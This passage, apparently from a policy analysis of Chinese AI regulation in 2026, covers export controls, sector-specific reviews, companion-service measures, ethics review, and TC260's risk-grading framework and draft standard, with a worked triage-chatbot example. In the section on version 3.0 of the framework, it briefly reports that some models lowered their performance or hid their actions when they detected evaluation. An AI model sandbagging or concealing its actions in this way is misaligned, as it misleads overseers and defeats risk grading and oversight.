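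The draft is more useful to a developer than the sentence on Manus because it names technologies in advance. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that it excludes access to models through programming interfaces but covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. A Chinese firm could therefore run such a model for foreign customers on its own servers without a licence, but need one to install it on the customers' servers.

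Some of the new entries depend on the same unpublished classifications as the older rules. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data". That phrase matches neither "important data" nor "core data" in the Data Security Law. The ban would also cover agents that serve key national information infrastructure, defence or core government work. If "key" infrastructure means the systems that sector regulators identify, a developer may need to know whether regulators have identified its customer's systems before it can tell whether it may export the agent.

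Days after the draft appeared, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) attributes the news to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. Foreign users had been running DeepSeek's models long before the registration. The registration suggests that officials are willing to let leading open models go abroad, but other developers can't use the decision as a precedent without knowing what the two companies submitted and how officials judged it.

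## Sectors that face stricter review

The CAC's rules on generative AI don't cover a loan-approval model that only bank staff use, but the financial regulator's guidelines treat credit approval as a high-risk use. Regulators in other sectors have added their own reviews, so a firm that doesn't have to file with the CAC may still face review by another regulator.

DLA Piper points out that China has no formal high-risk category for AI as a whole. A firm has to look up the rules for its own sector. In finance, medicine and transport, these rules deal mainly with mistakes that cost people money or injure them. In news, officials are mainly concerned about influence on public opinion. Companion services and ethics review involve both kinds of harm.

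| Sector or use | Main texts | Regulator or issuing body | Trigger for extra review or limits | What the firm must do | Is the trigger published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Guiding opinions, June 2026 | National Financial Regulatory Administration | A high-risk use, such as credit approval | Get its own risk committee's approval and keep human oversight | Yes, as an open-ended list |
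| Healthcare | Guide to classifying medical software, 2021; TC260 draft, June 2026 | National Medical Products Administration; TC260 | Software that analyses medical-device data for a medical purpose | Register the software; under the draft, have doctors confirm AI output | Yes |
| Connected vehicles | Opinions on market access, 2021 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Adding or updating automated driving through a software upgrade | Get approval first | Yes |
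| Education | School guidelines, 2025; TC260 draft, June 2026 | An education ministry committee; TC260 | Use by primary pupils | Keep pupils from using open-ended tools alone | Yes, but not binding |
| Human-like companions | Interim measures, July 2026 | CAC and four other bodies | Launch, major change, user numbers or possible effects on national security | Assess security and report to the provincial cyberspace office | Yes, partly as numbers and partly as general phrases |
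| News | Recommendation rules, 2022 | CAC | Providing online news | Get a permit and use approved sources | Yes, with a list of sources |
| Sensitive AI research | Ethics review measures, 2026 | Industry ministry and nine other departments | One of three listed activities | Pass a second review by outside experts | Yes, but in general phrases |

### Finance: a list of high-risk uses

The National Financial Regulatory Administration issued its guiding opinions on AI in banking and insurance on June 18, 2026. They rank below departmental rules, but they come from the body that licenses and inspects the firms they cover. Point 16 lists the high-risk uses: moving money, valuing assets, approving credit, underwriting insurance, settling claims and managing risk. It also includes generative AI that directly concerns customers' interests and directly affects whether they enter a financial contract.

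A bank's own risk management committee must approve any high-risk use of AI before the bank introduces it. The bank must then monitor the system, let staff intervene at key points, decide in advance when to shut it down, and keep a backup system or a manual process ready. If nobody can adequately explain how the model reaches its results, the model may only assist, and a person must make the final decision. For important decisions about customers, the bank must also keep the original data and a record of the model's reasoning.

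Suppose a bank wants to use generative AI for three tasks:

- **Summarising internal meetings.** This matches nothing on the list, so the bank can follow its ordinary procedures.
- **Telling customers when branches open.** This is unlikely to be high-risk, but the bank must report it to the regulator because it serves the public.
- **Recommending which loan applications to refuse.** This is high-risk. The bank needs its committee's approval and must report the use to the regulator, even if customers never see the tool.

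A compliance officer could sort these tasks without predicting their effect on national security, but the list's scope is unclear. In the Chinese sentence, "generative AI" comes at the end and grammatically seems to apply to every item. On that reading, an older credit-scoring model that calculates a number without generating text is not automatically high-risk, although it could do the same damage. Another reading applies "generative" only to the last group of uses. A careful bank will probably take this wider reading, especially since point 15 requires it to grade all its AI applications anyway.

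The opinions also restrict banks' internal tools. Under point 5, any generative model that a bank brings in from outside must have completed filing with the cyberspace authorities, so a bank can't rely on the CAC's exemption for internal tools to run an unfiled foreign model for its staff. Banks also can't train generative models on customers' names, identity numbers, phone numbers or bank card numbers.

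Larry Catá Backer (2026), a legal scholar who republished the text on his blog, thinks it does not break new ground. That is a fair description of its general principles, but the list gives banks a set of named uses that they can check before launch, which the CAC's generative AI measures do not. The reporting duty in point 29 is less precise, because it has no deadline and doesn't specify whether banks should report before or after launch.

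### Healthcare, cars and schools

TC260 released draft security guides for healthcare and education in June 2026 and took comments until June 24. Under the healthcare draft, doctors make the decisions and AI may only assist them. A doctor must review and confirm any diagnosis or treatment plan that AI suggests. Hospitals should also tell patients how much AI is involved, and patients may refuse it, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026).

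China's 2022 rules on online medical consultations already forbid AI software from standing in for a doctor and ban automatically generated prescriptions. The draft TC260 guide would extend this principle to AI in medicine generally, though only as guidance.

For a software company, the more important question is often whether its product counts as a medical device. Under a 2021 guide from the National Medical Products Administration, software is a device if it analyses data from medical devices, such as CT scans, for a medical purpose. A program that uses a new and unproven algorithm to judge whether a lung nodule is cancerous goes into class III, the strictest class. A program that only measures the nodule goes into class II. Deciding whether an algorithm counts as proven takes some judgement, but a developer can largely classify the product from its input and function.

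Under this test, a chatbot that works only from a patient's own description of symptoms also normally falls outside the device rules, because it does not process medical-device data. The TC260 draft would help here because it covers how people use AI in treatment. But its main safeguard depends on a doctor checking the answer, and a person using a chatbot at home may not have one.

Rules for cars can also use fairly concrete triggers. Under the industry ministry's 2021 opinions on connected vehicles, a carmaker needs approval to add or update automated driving functions through an online software upgrade. An engineer can usually tell whether an upgrade changes how the car drives itself.

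Physical risks are also easier to test. TC260's general draft on AI applications, published in January 2026 as the basis for its sector guides, recommends checking that AI-controlled machines don't shake violently, freeze repeatedly or collide with things unexpectedly. A robot maker can count collisions, for example. The draft also recommends that people who share a space with a machine be able to shut it down easily by hand. For services that can spread opinions, it recommends enough human monitors for the scale of the service but doesn't give a ratio, so a news app has no similar way to measure whether it has enough.

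In education, age can provide a simple criterion. In 2025, an education ministry committee issued guidelines against letting primary school pupils use open-ended content generation on their own. The TC260 draft would add a security guide for the sector on top of the general one. Neither text is binding law, but companies that sell to schools can expect both to affect what schools buy. A product that also acts as a pupil's friend may come under much stricter rules.

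### Companion services: numbers beside general phrases

The CAC and four other bodies issued interim measures on human-like interactive services on April 10, 2026, effective July 15. According to a full translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, the measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need consent from a parent or guardian to use other human-like services.

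Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and parental controls. Adults get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the provider must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

#### What counts as a companion?

Han Kun (2025) asked whether chats that only provide knowledge would fall outside the draft measures. The final text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, as long as they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also of Han Kun, see continuity as the key distinction, so that the measures cover long-term emotional companionship but not a single conversation with a customer service bot.

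This works well for clear cases, but less well for a maths tutor that remembers a pupil's fear of exams and offers comfort every evening. The tutor is an education service, but the exclusion no longer applies if the comfort amounts to continuing emotional interaction. The measures don't specify how many conversations or days make interaction "continuing". Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also find that the definitions need work. They propose combining a general definition with a list of examples, which would at least give the tutor's maker some cases for comparison.

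#### When a provider must assess its service

Article 22 lists five triggers for a security assessment and also lets officials demand one. Some of the triggers are much easier for a provider to apply than others.

| Trigger | Can the provider tell when it applies? |
|---|---|
| Launching the service or adding a related function | Usually, once it knows that the measures cover the product |
| New technology that causes a major change in the service | Not always, because "major" has no definition |
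| At least 1 million registered users, or at least 100,000 monthly active users | Yes, from its own records |
| Security risks that may affect national security, the public interest and similar interests | Often not |
| Other circumstances set by the CAC and other departments | Only after they announce them |
| A notice from a provincial or higher cyberspace office | Yes, once the notice arrives |

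Reaching either user threshold is enough to trigger the duty. *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives one million registered users as an example of the thresholds but doesn't mention the one for monthly active users. A company that relied on this example could miss its duty if its app had 600,000 registered users and 150,000 monthly active users, because it would already have crossed the monthly threshold.

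Small services are not exempt, because launching a service requires an assessment. Suppose a company opens a companion app for retired people in August 2026 with 300 users. It must assess the app even though the app is far below both thresholds. By December the app has 104,000 monthly users, so the company must assess it again. Adding a function that imitates a late husband's voice would probably require another assessment. Replacing the underlying model might too, but the company would have to decide whether the service had changed in a major way.

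The user thresholds may matter most for services that were already running when the measures took effect. The owner of a small, unchanged app could argue that it had not launched anything under the new rules, but that argument would fail once the app passed 100,000 monthly users. The measures don't set a deadline for the assessment after an app passes the threshold, or explain how to count users if the companion is one feature of a much larger app.

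The fourth trigger is far harder to apply. Commenting on the December 2025 draft, Han Kun contrasted user numbers with the phrase "may affect national security", which leaves room for interpretation. The draft, as Huanqiu published it, also covered possible harm to the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, and a lack of security measures. The final version dropped these two items, which narrowed the trigger somewhat, but kept national security and the public interest without giving examples. If users of the retirement app start discussing a local protest with their virtual friends, the company can't tell from Article 22 whether it needs a new assessment.

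#### What happens next

The assessment covers training data, safeguards for minors and older people, emergency handling, complaints, and the number, age and usage time of users. The company sends its report to the provincial cyberspace office, which reviews these reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. App stores must also check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing. They must refuse, suspend, remove or attach a warning to apps that break the rules.

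If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be ordered to stop the service and fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes actual harm. These fines are small for a large platform, but losing the service would cost it much more. Criminal law can also apply. Yin and colleagues report that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, faces prosecution over pornographic content it generated.

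Li reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that some large platforms suspended their role-play characters pending further review, and attributes this to the extensive new requirements. The measures include many duties besides the assessment, so the suspensions don't show that the vague national security trigger caused them.

Lawyers disagree about whether the measures apply to companies abroad. In *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Latham & Watkins considers this unlikely because the measures, unlike those on generative AI, don't mention offshore providers. Han Kun thought the wording of the draft could cover services offered from abroad to people in China. The final text still refers to services for the public in China, so a foreign provider with Chinese users would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

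A companion with a human face may soon have to meet further requirements. In April 2026 the CAC published draft measures on digital virtual humans, which would require a person's separate consent before anyone uses their sensitive information to build a likeness. If the person withdraws consent, the virtual human would have to be removed. The draft also covers the use of dead people's likenesses, so the imitation of the late husband could fall under both sets of measures.

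### News: strict rules with a checkable list

Companion services worry officials partly because they can harm individual users. The stricter rules on news have more to do with what large numbers of people read and believe. Under the 2022 recommendation rules, a company that uses algorithms to provide online news needs a news permit. It may not generate fake news or distribute news from sources outside the range the state has set. The deep synthesis rules also forbid using the technology to produce or spread fake news.

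The CAC publishes a list of sources whose reports other websites may republish. The 2021 edition had more than 1,300 entries. The list restricts what people can read, but companies can apply it easily. An engineer can program a news app to reject every article from an unlisted source, without deciding whether the article might disturb public opinion.

Other duties in the same rules are much vaguer. For example, companies may not use algorithms to manipulate search rankings or control trending topics in ways that influence public opinion. Every ranking influences what people see, so a company has to judge when ordinary editing becomes forbidden influence. A sector that officials treat strictly for political reasons can therefore have some very clear criteria and some very vague ones.

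Under Article 2 of the generative AI measures, any other state rules on news publishing, film production and artistic work take precedence, but the article doesn't name them. A newspaper that wants to use a chatbot to write summaries has to find those rules itself, and completing the CAC's model filing does not give it a news permit.

### Ethics review and the second opinion

Some AI projects need an ethics review during research and development, well before they have users. In spring 2026, the industry ministry and nine other departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review. These cover research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The measures took effect on the day they were issued. Accounts differ on whether that was March 20, April 2 or April 3, which could matter for projects that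 began in those two weeks.

According to CSET's introduction to an English version of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, reviewers should confirm that the technology doesn't endanger human lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". "Ethics" therefore covers both physical safety and political influence.

The full text in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* sets out the procedure:

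1. The project leader applies to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if it has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithm, the data sources, the intended users, the ethical risks and an emergency plan.
2. Under the general procedure, at least five committee members meet, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. If it refuses or wants changes, it must give reasons or suggest what to change. The applicant has three working days to appeal.
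3. If the project is on a special list, the organisation must also apply for a second review. Local or national authorities set up a panel of experts, which checks the first opinion and responds within 30 days.
4. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion. It then checks a listed project at least every six months, compared with every 12 months for other projects.

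The list contains three activities. Duan, Wang and colleagues suggest products that might fall under each.

| Listed activity | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Developing systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions, or life and health | A companion robot |
| Developing models, applications or systems able to mobilise the public and guide social consciousness | Virtual presenters with a mass audience, or an AI opinion leader |
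| Developing highly autonomous decision systems for settings with safety or health risks | An industrial robot that makes its own decisions |

This list is published, but it is much harder to use than the financial regulator's. A bank knows whether a tool approves credit, but a developer may not know whether a recommendation model can "guide social consciousness", a phrase that the measures don't define. The CAC's public-opinion criterion for filing applies if a service has public opinion attributes *or* can mobilise society, whereas the ethics list joins its two capabilities with "and". Read literally, the ethics list would be narrower because a model would need both capabilities, though reviewers could still interpret it broadly.

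A user threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because a model under development may have no users. The departments could instead name functions that a developer could recognise at the design stage, such as choosing which political posts millions of people see or running large groups of automated accounts.

The triggers for the first and third activities are also unclear, even though the concern is physical harm. The measures provide no scale for judging "strongly affect" or "highly autonomous." Different panels might disagree about whether a factory robot that stops when a person comes near, or one that plans its own route around people, is highly autonomous.

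#### What changed in 2026

The second review is not new. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, trace both the list of activities and the expert review to the general science ethics measures of 2023. The three AI activities were already on the 2023 list in almost the same words. Wei Yiming, an expert whom Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, quotes, calls the new text an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing system. The changes are mainly in how organisations carry out the review:

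- **Criteria for AI.** Reviewers now focus on human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The 2025 draft had five points, according to Xinmin Evening News (2025), and did not list well-being or privacy separately. It had a separate point on staff qualifications, which the final text includes under accountability.
- **Outside service centres.** Local authorities and ministries can set up centres that review projects for other organisations. A centre can't carry out both the first and the second review of the same project.
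- **Committees.** The draft told organisations to set up AI ethics committees if they had the means. The final text instead requires committees in line with the 2023 measures.

Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires an organisation to have a committee if it works in AI, medicine or the life sciences and its research touches ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may set one up according to their needs. Geopolitechs goes too far in concluding from the last change that every university, research institution and company developing AI must have one. A small company that makes software for sorting invoices could reasonably decide that it doesn't need a committee.

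The industry ministry has since started a pilot programme in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The pilots could produce more detailed local criteria. For now, the outcome for a borderline project may depend on which province's panel reviews it.

#### When filing replaces the experts

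A company may be able to skip the second review if its project already needs registration, filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI. Article 26 allows this only if that procedure makes ethical compliance a condition of approval or part of supervision. Han Kun (2026) also reads the exemption as covering only completed filings that include ethics review.

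Companies can't easily tell whether their filing qualifies for the exemption from expert review. Geopolitechs writes that companies must now submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, which would support the exemption. But the ethics measures don't include this requirement or name the filings that qualify. A developer would be safer getting written confirmation from the authority in charge of ethics review before skipping expert review.

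Oddly, the exemption may also leave unreleased models subject to more review than public ones. A company that opens a persuasive chatbot to millions of people may avoid the second review, by experts, because it has filed the model with the CAC, while a laboratory that keeps a similar model in-house has no filing and may have to undergo that review.

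## Risk grades for AI applications

A common risk scale could remove oddities like this one, because a persuasive model in a laboratory and one on the market would each get a grade based on the harm it could do. The CAC has promised such grading in its rules since 2022. A draft national standard for it appeared only in July 2026, and no legal duty depends on its grades yet.

### What the rules promised

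Article 23 of the recommendation rules requires the CAC and the telecommunications, police and market regulators to set up "graded and classified" security management for algorithms (算法分级分类安全管理制度). It lists the factors for grading providers but doesn't set out the grades.

The 2023 generative AI measures repeated the promise. Article 3 commits the state to "inclusive and prudent" supervision by class and grade (包容审慎和分类分级监管). Article 16 requires the relevant national departments to write rules or guidelines for this supervision, taking account of the technology's features and its uses in particular industries. Neither article sets a deadline for writing them.

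The CAC's public filing lists classify algorithms (分类) by function, such as generating content, ranking items or scheduling work like deliveries, but they don't show any grades (分级). A news app with 300 million users and a recipe app with 3,000 can appear under the same label. If officials grade providers internally, they haven't published the results.

The most detailed later text on generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the same pass rates for every service. The financial regulator's 2026 list of high-risk uses comes closer to meeting Article 16, which is meant to be applied industry by industry. Regulators have therefore done something, but a list for banks doesn't help a hospital or a games company.

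The abstract of one Chinese law article, *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理*, also notes this gap. It says the idea of graded AI governance was beginning to take shape in China, but the design of specific rules was still "blank" (空白). The article recommends a dedicated AI law, with duties in proportion to each grade and a regulatory sandbox where companies could try out new products with some exemptions.

### Three versions of the framework

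TC260 has worked on the problem through its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. Version 1.0, available in English as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), proposed that China classify and grade AI systems, and register those whose computing and reasoning capacity passed a threshold it didn't specify. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, judged in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the first version had introduced only the concept of grading.

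Version 2.0, of September 2025, added three factors for grading risk and five levels. The factors are easiest to understand if one imagines the same language model in different products:

- **Application scenario.** The model could write birthday poems or help to dispatch ambulances.
- **Level of intelligence.** It could suggest an ambulance route for a dispatcher to approve, or send the ambulance itself.
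- **Scale of application.** It could serve one ambulance station or every station in a province.

SESEC translates the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Sheehan and Singer found the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and noted that the framework leaves sector regulators to adapt the system to their own fields. A health regulator, for instance, could decide how many patients count as large scale.

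The CAC's announcement modestly described version 2.0 as a "technical document" that was, among other things, "exploring risk grading methods", in the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

#### What version 3.0 adds

TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drew up the text with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. State media presented grading as one of the main changes, with 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reporting that the new version puts more weight on classification and grading, and on matching measures to the level of risk.

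The official text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), calls in its second principle for regulators and companies to grade risks by "dimensions such as" scenario, level of intelligence and scale, and to match their countermeasures to the grade. These are the three factors from 2025, but the Chinese word 等 ("such as") leaves room for others. The appendix on the grading principles takes up three pages of the Chinese text, compared with nine for the appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

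The first principle calls for timely measures against risks that endanger the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development. It doesn't rank these interests or connect them with the five levels. Chinese grading standards don't usually include human survival and development among the interests they protect, but its inclusion here fits the framework's concern that AI systems might escape human control.

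The new version also gives agents and physical robots their own categories of risk. In a state television interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng explained this as a structural change, because what an agent does online can now spill over into the physical world. This makes the level of intelligence more important for grading than it was for chatbots that only answered questions.

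But the level of intelligence may be hard to measure. TC260 reports that some models strategically lowered their performance or concealed their actions after detecting that they were being evaluated. A company that honestly follows the method could still grade such a model a level too low based on its test results. Scenario and scale don't have this problem, since a company knows where it sells a product and can count the users.

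### The draft standard of July 2026

The framework gives principles, and the draft standard is supposed to turn them into a method. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications (Draft for Comments)* (Mok, 2026) gives the date of issue as July 15, 2026, less than ten months after TC260 called for participants. According to China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, developers and operators apply the method to their own AI applications in two stages.

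| Stage | Question | What the draft uses |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | What kinds of risk does the application have? | Its scenario, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services |
| | | Its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously |
| | | Its capability and degree of autonomy |
| Grading | How serious are those risks? | The probability that each risk occurs and the severity of its effects |
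| Result | Which level applies? | Low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major; the strictest result prevails |

An appendix sorts the risks into five domains. Four of them are ethics, information, cyber systems and the physical world, and the fifth combines cognition with derivative risks. This list is much broader than a cybersecurity standard would normally need. A hacked account is a risk to cyber systems and a robot that injures someone is a risk in the physical world, while a chatbot that gradually changes what its users believe could come under cognition.

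The framework grades risk directly by features such as the scenario and the number of users. The draft uses an application's features to identify its risks, then grades those risks by probability and severity. The draft's method is better risk analysis, because two hospital chatbots can have the same features and very different error rates. But a small company would find it harder to use, because it can count its users more easily than it can forecast harm.

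The draft also no longer treats scale, meaning the number of users, as a separate dimension. Its three dimensions are scenario, task and capability. Scale can still affect the grade, because a fault in a popular product will probably occur more often and harm more people. The size of this effect depends on how the grader estimates probability and severity.

#### How severe is severe?

China Briefing does not describe the draft's scales for probability and severity or mention any special treatment of harm to national security or the public interest. TC260 could naturally follow the multi-level protection scheme and the data-grading standard, which both put national security above private interests.

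If the AI standard copied the protection scheme's minimum of level 3 for any harm to national security, a chatbot that could plausibly spread political rumours might be graded "relatively serious" however rarely it did so. Without that minimum, its developer could argue that the rumours were too infrequent to justify a high grade.

Chinese regulators have put numbers on these adjectives before. The draft's upper four levels have the same names as the four classes of workplace accident in a State Council regulation of 2007:

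| Accident class | Deaths | Or serious injuries | Or direct losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Less than 10 million yuan |
| Relatively serious | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million yuan |
| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million yuan |
| Extraordinarily major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million yuan or more |

A factory owner and an inspector can both count deaths, so they have little to argue about. AI grading can't copy the table completely because it has to predict harm, and some harms, such as a change in what people believe, are hard to count. Similar thresholds would still be practical for physical injuries.

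#### Is the consultation open until 2027?

China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert both give September 13, 2027 as the deadline for comments on the draft. China Briefing calls the 14-month window unusually long and suggests that TC260 expects a lot of input from industry.

A mistake in the year is more likely. September 13, 2026 is exactly 60 days after July 15, and 60 days is the usual minimum for consultations on Chinese national standards. According to USITO (2026), a trade group for US technology companies, TC260 also allowed 60 days for its next large batch, publishing seven drafts on August 26 and taking comments until October 25. The two sources that give 2027 may have copied the same error, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

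If the deadline was in 2026, the committee may already be revising the text, and a company that plans to comment next summer will be too late. Asking the secretariat now would be safer.

### Grading a triage chatbot

Suppose the only hospital in a rural county puts a triage chatbot in its phone app. Patients describe their symptoms, and the chatbot sends them to the emergency department, a same-day clinic, or a routine appointment next week. A nurse checks the first two groups, but the chatbot books the routine appointments itself and nobody checks them.

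The hospital tests the chatbot on 5,000 old cases. In five of them, it gives a routine appointment to someone who needed emergency care. About 1,000 patients a day will use the chatbot.

Suppose two careful firms grade the application independently, both using the accident classes above for physical harm. The draft's own scales could differ, so the levels the firms reach are only illustrations.

**1. Identify the scenario.** Both firms choose healthcare, and the second also chooses public services because the county has no other hospital. This difference needn't matter much, since the firms could agree to include both scenarios.

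**2. Identify the task.** The first firm calls the chatbot decision support, because patients can ignore its advice and go to the emergency department. The second thinks it is closer to autonomous control, at least for the routine group, because it books the appointment without a nurse. Each description fits some patients, so this is the first step where the firms could reasonably list different risks.

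The third step is to assess the chatbot's capability. It can hold a conversation and use the booking system, but it can't prescribe drugs or change a patient's records. Both firms consider its autonomy limited.

**4. Estimating the probability.** The test found one dangerous error in every 1,000 conversations. The two firms rate the probability differently only because they use different units. The first calls the error unlikely because it considers a single conversation, while the second calls it almost certain because it considers the whole service, where the same rate means about one misdirected emergency a day.

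**5. Estimate the severity.** The first firm treats each error as a separate event that could kill one patient, which would be "general" on the accident scale. The second firm adds up a year's errors, or about 365 misdirected patients. If the delay killed 3% of them, about 11 people would die, which would be "major".

**6. Grade the other domains and take the strictest result.** The firms also have to judge risks that they can't count as easily.

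| Domain | Possible failure | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker reaches the booking system through the chatbot | General | General |
| Information | Patients' descriptions of their symptoms leak | General | Relatively serious |
| Physical world | A patient with a heart attack gets an appointment next week | General | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Patients trust the chatbot and ignore worsening symptoms | Low | General |
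| Ethics | The chatbot underrates symptoms that older people describe in dialect | Low | General |
| **Whole application** | | **General** | **Major** |

The grades are two levels apart, mostly because of steps 4 and 5. TC260 could remove much of this difference by adding one sentence that tells graders to count expected harm over a year of normal use. The second firm's approach seems better for a public service, since a regulator should care how many patients die and not only how safe each conversation is. A drawback is that a chatbot with the same error rate in a hospital a tenth the size would get a lower grade, although each patient would face the same danger.

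Much as with the booking chatbot graded under the protection scheme, the public interest and national security would probably be relevant because the service could break down and because it holds health information on most of the county's residents.

#### The effect of the strictest-result rule

The rule helps safety because a hospital can't use good data protection to offset a chatbot that misses heart attacks. It also makes the overall grade depend on the most pessimistic of several judgements.

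Suppose careful graders call a risk "general" four times out of five and "relatively serious" once. Two such graders will disagree on one domain about 32 per cent of the time. If they judge five similar domains independently and take the highest result, each will reach "relatively serious" about 67 per cent of the time, and they will disagree on the final grade about 44 per cent of the time. Real judgements aren't independent, since a cautious person tends to be cautious everywhere, but the rule of taking the highest result can still turn small differences of opinion into different grades.

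A hospital can reduce the disagreement by changing the product. If a nurse reviewed every routine appointment, both firms would probably call the chatbot decision support. The hospital could also expect to miss fewer emergencies, provided the nurse had enough time to read the cases. China Briefing recommends that companies design a product and its human oversight around the grade they want, because changing a live application costs far more.

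The hospital would have to grade the chatbot again from time to time. China Briefing expects grading to become a continuing process and advises companies to keep records of their grades, risk assessments and the events that should trigger a new assessment. For the triage chatbot, sensible triggers would include a new model, a second hospital joining the service, or a death after a routine referral.

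### Does any duty depend on a grade?

For now, the firm that chose "general" and the firm that chose "major" would have the same legal duties, because the standard is still a draft and no law or departmental rule refers to its levels. Under the older criteria, the hospital may still have to file or register the chatbot, and it must check whether the software is a medical device.

The framework isn't binding either. In the television interview carried by 杭州网, Wen described it as a guiding document, but one that regulators could use as a ruler (尺子) to measure companies. Companies that follow it might also earn more trust from customers. An inspector who uses it as a ruler could treat a company's failure to grade its risks as a sign of poor management, even though no rule requires grading.

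A final version would probably become a recommended standard (GB/T). Regulators use such standards to help enforce statutes. China Briefing points to the large penalties under these statutes, including fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover for mishandling personal information. The fines are for breaking the statutes, so a hospital wouldn't owe one just for wrongly choosing "general".

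Grades could become compulsory in several ways. The CAC could require a security assessment for every application graded "major" or above. A sector regulator could make a certain grade a condition for approval. State-owned companies could ask for a grade in their tenders, which China Briefing thinks may happen before the law requires one. A small supplier would then need a grade to win the contract.

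In July 2026, TC260 also called for participants to draft security documents on AI applications in finance, healthcare and broadcasting. These sector documents could add details that a general method lacks, such as an acceptable rate of missed emergencies.

The state has chosen a stronger instrument for AI agents, a mandatory standard. 国家标准委 (2026), the Standardization Administration, has ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards, including one on basic security requirements for agent applications. Under the Standardization Law, mandatory standards are meant for requirements that protect things such as life, property and national security. If the agent standard set stricter requirements for "major" applications than for "general" ones, it would give the grading method legal force. Companies that build agents therefore have more reason to prepare for grading than those that sell simple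 writing assistants.

### What the scholars' drafts would do instead

Two groups of Chinese scholars have proposed AI laws with fewer categories and clearer consequences. Neither draft has legal force.

The earlier draft comes from a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and appeared in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It proposes a "negative list" of AI products and services. Developing or providing anything on the list would require a permit from a national AI authority, while products off the list would only require filing. The authority would write and regularly update the list, considering how important each kind of AI is to the economy and society and how much harm its misuse could do to national security, the public interest and other protected interests.

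The second proposal, the 2024 draft by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, creates a category called "critical AI" (关键人工智能). This covers AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above certain thresholds for computing power, parameter count or use. Developers and providers of critical AI would have extra safety duties.

| | Model Law 1.0 | Zhang and colleagues' draft | TC260's draft standard |
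|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | On or off the negative list | Critical AI or other AI | Five levels |
| Who applies the broad terms first? | The authority, when it writes the list | Mainly the company, using the types in the law | The company, for each risk |
| Consequence of the highest category | A permit is required | Extra safety duties | None yet |
| The triage chatbot | Depends on whether the list names it | Probably critical, because errors can cost lives | "General" or "major" in the example above |

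The Model Law would have officials decide once, in a public list, what threatens national security, so that each company does not have to predict it. A hospital could look up "medical triage" and get an answer in minutes. How useful that answer is would depend on the list, which the draft leaves for the authority to write. If the authority filled it with phrases such as "AI that may affect social stability", companies would still have to predict what officials consider a threat.

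Zhang and colleagues' draft puts more of the answer in the law itself. The hospital can see that triage can affect someone's life without estimating a probability. The category is less clear in borderline cases, because sector regulators often don't publish how they identify critical infrastructure, and the draft doesn't set the level of computing power or use that makes a foundation model critical.

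Both proposals are simpler but less detailed. A triage chatbot that misses one emergency in a thousand would fall into the same category as one that misses one in a million, so a hospital wouldn't get credit for using the safer one. Unlike five voluntary grades, a permit system would also make a start-up wait for an official decision before beginning work on a listed product. The Model Law's permits would cover development as well as public services, so a laboratory could need one for a persuasive model it never intended to release.

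## Can a firm predict which duties apply?

A public list like the one in the Model Law would answer a common complaint about China's current system, that a firm can't tell in advance what the law requires of it. The complaint rests on a chain of four claims:

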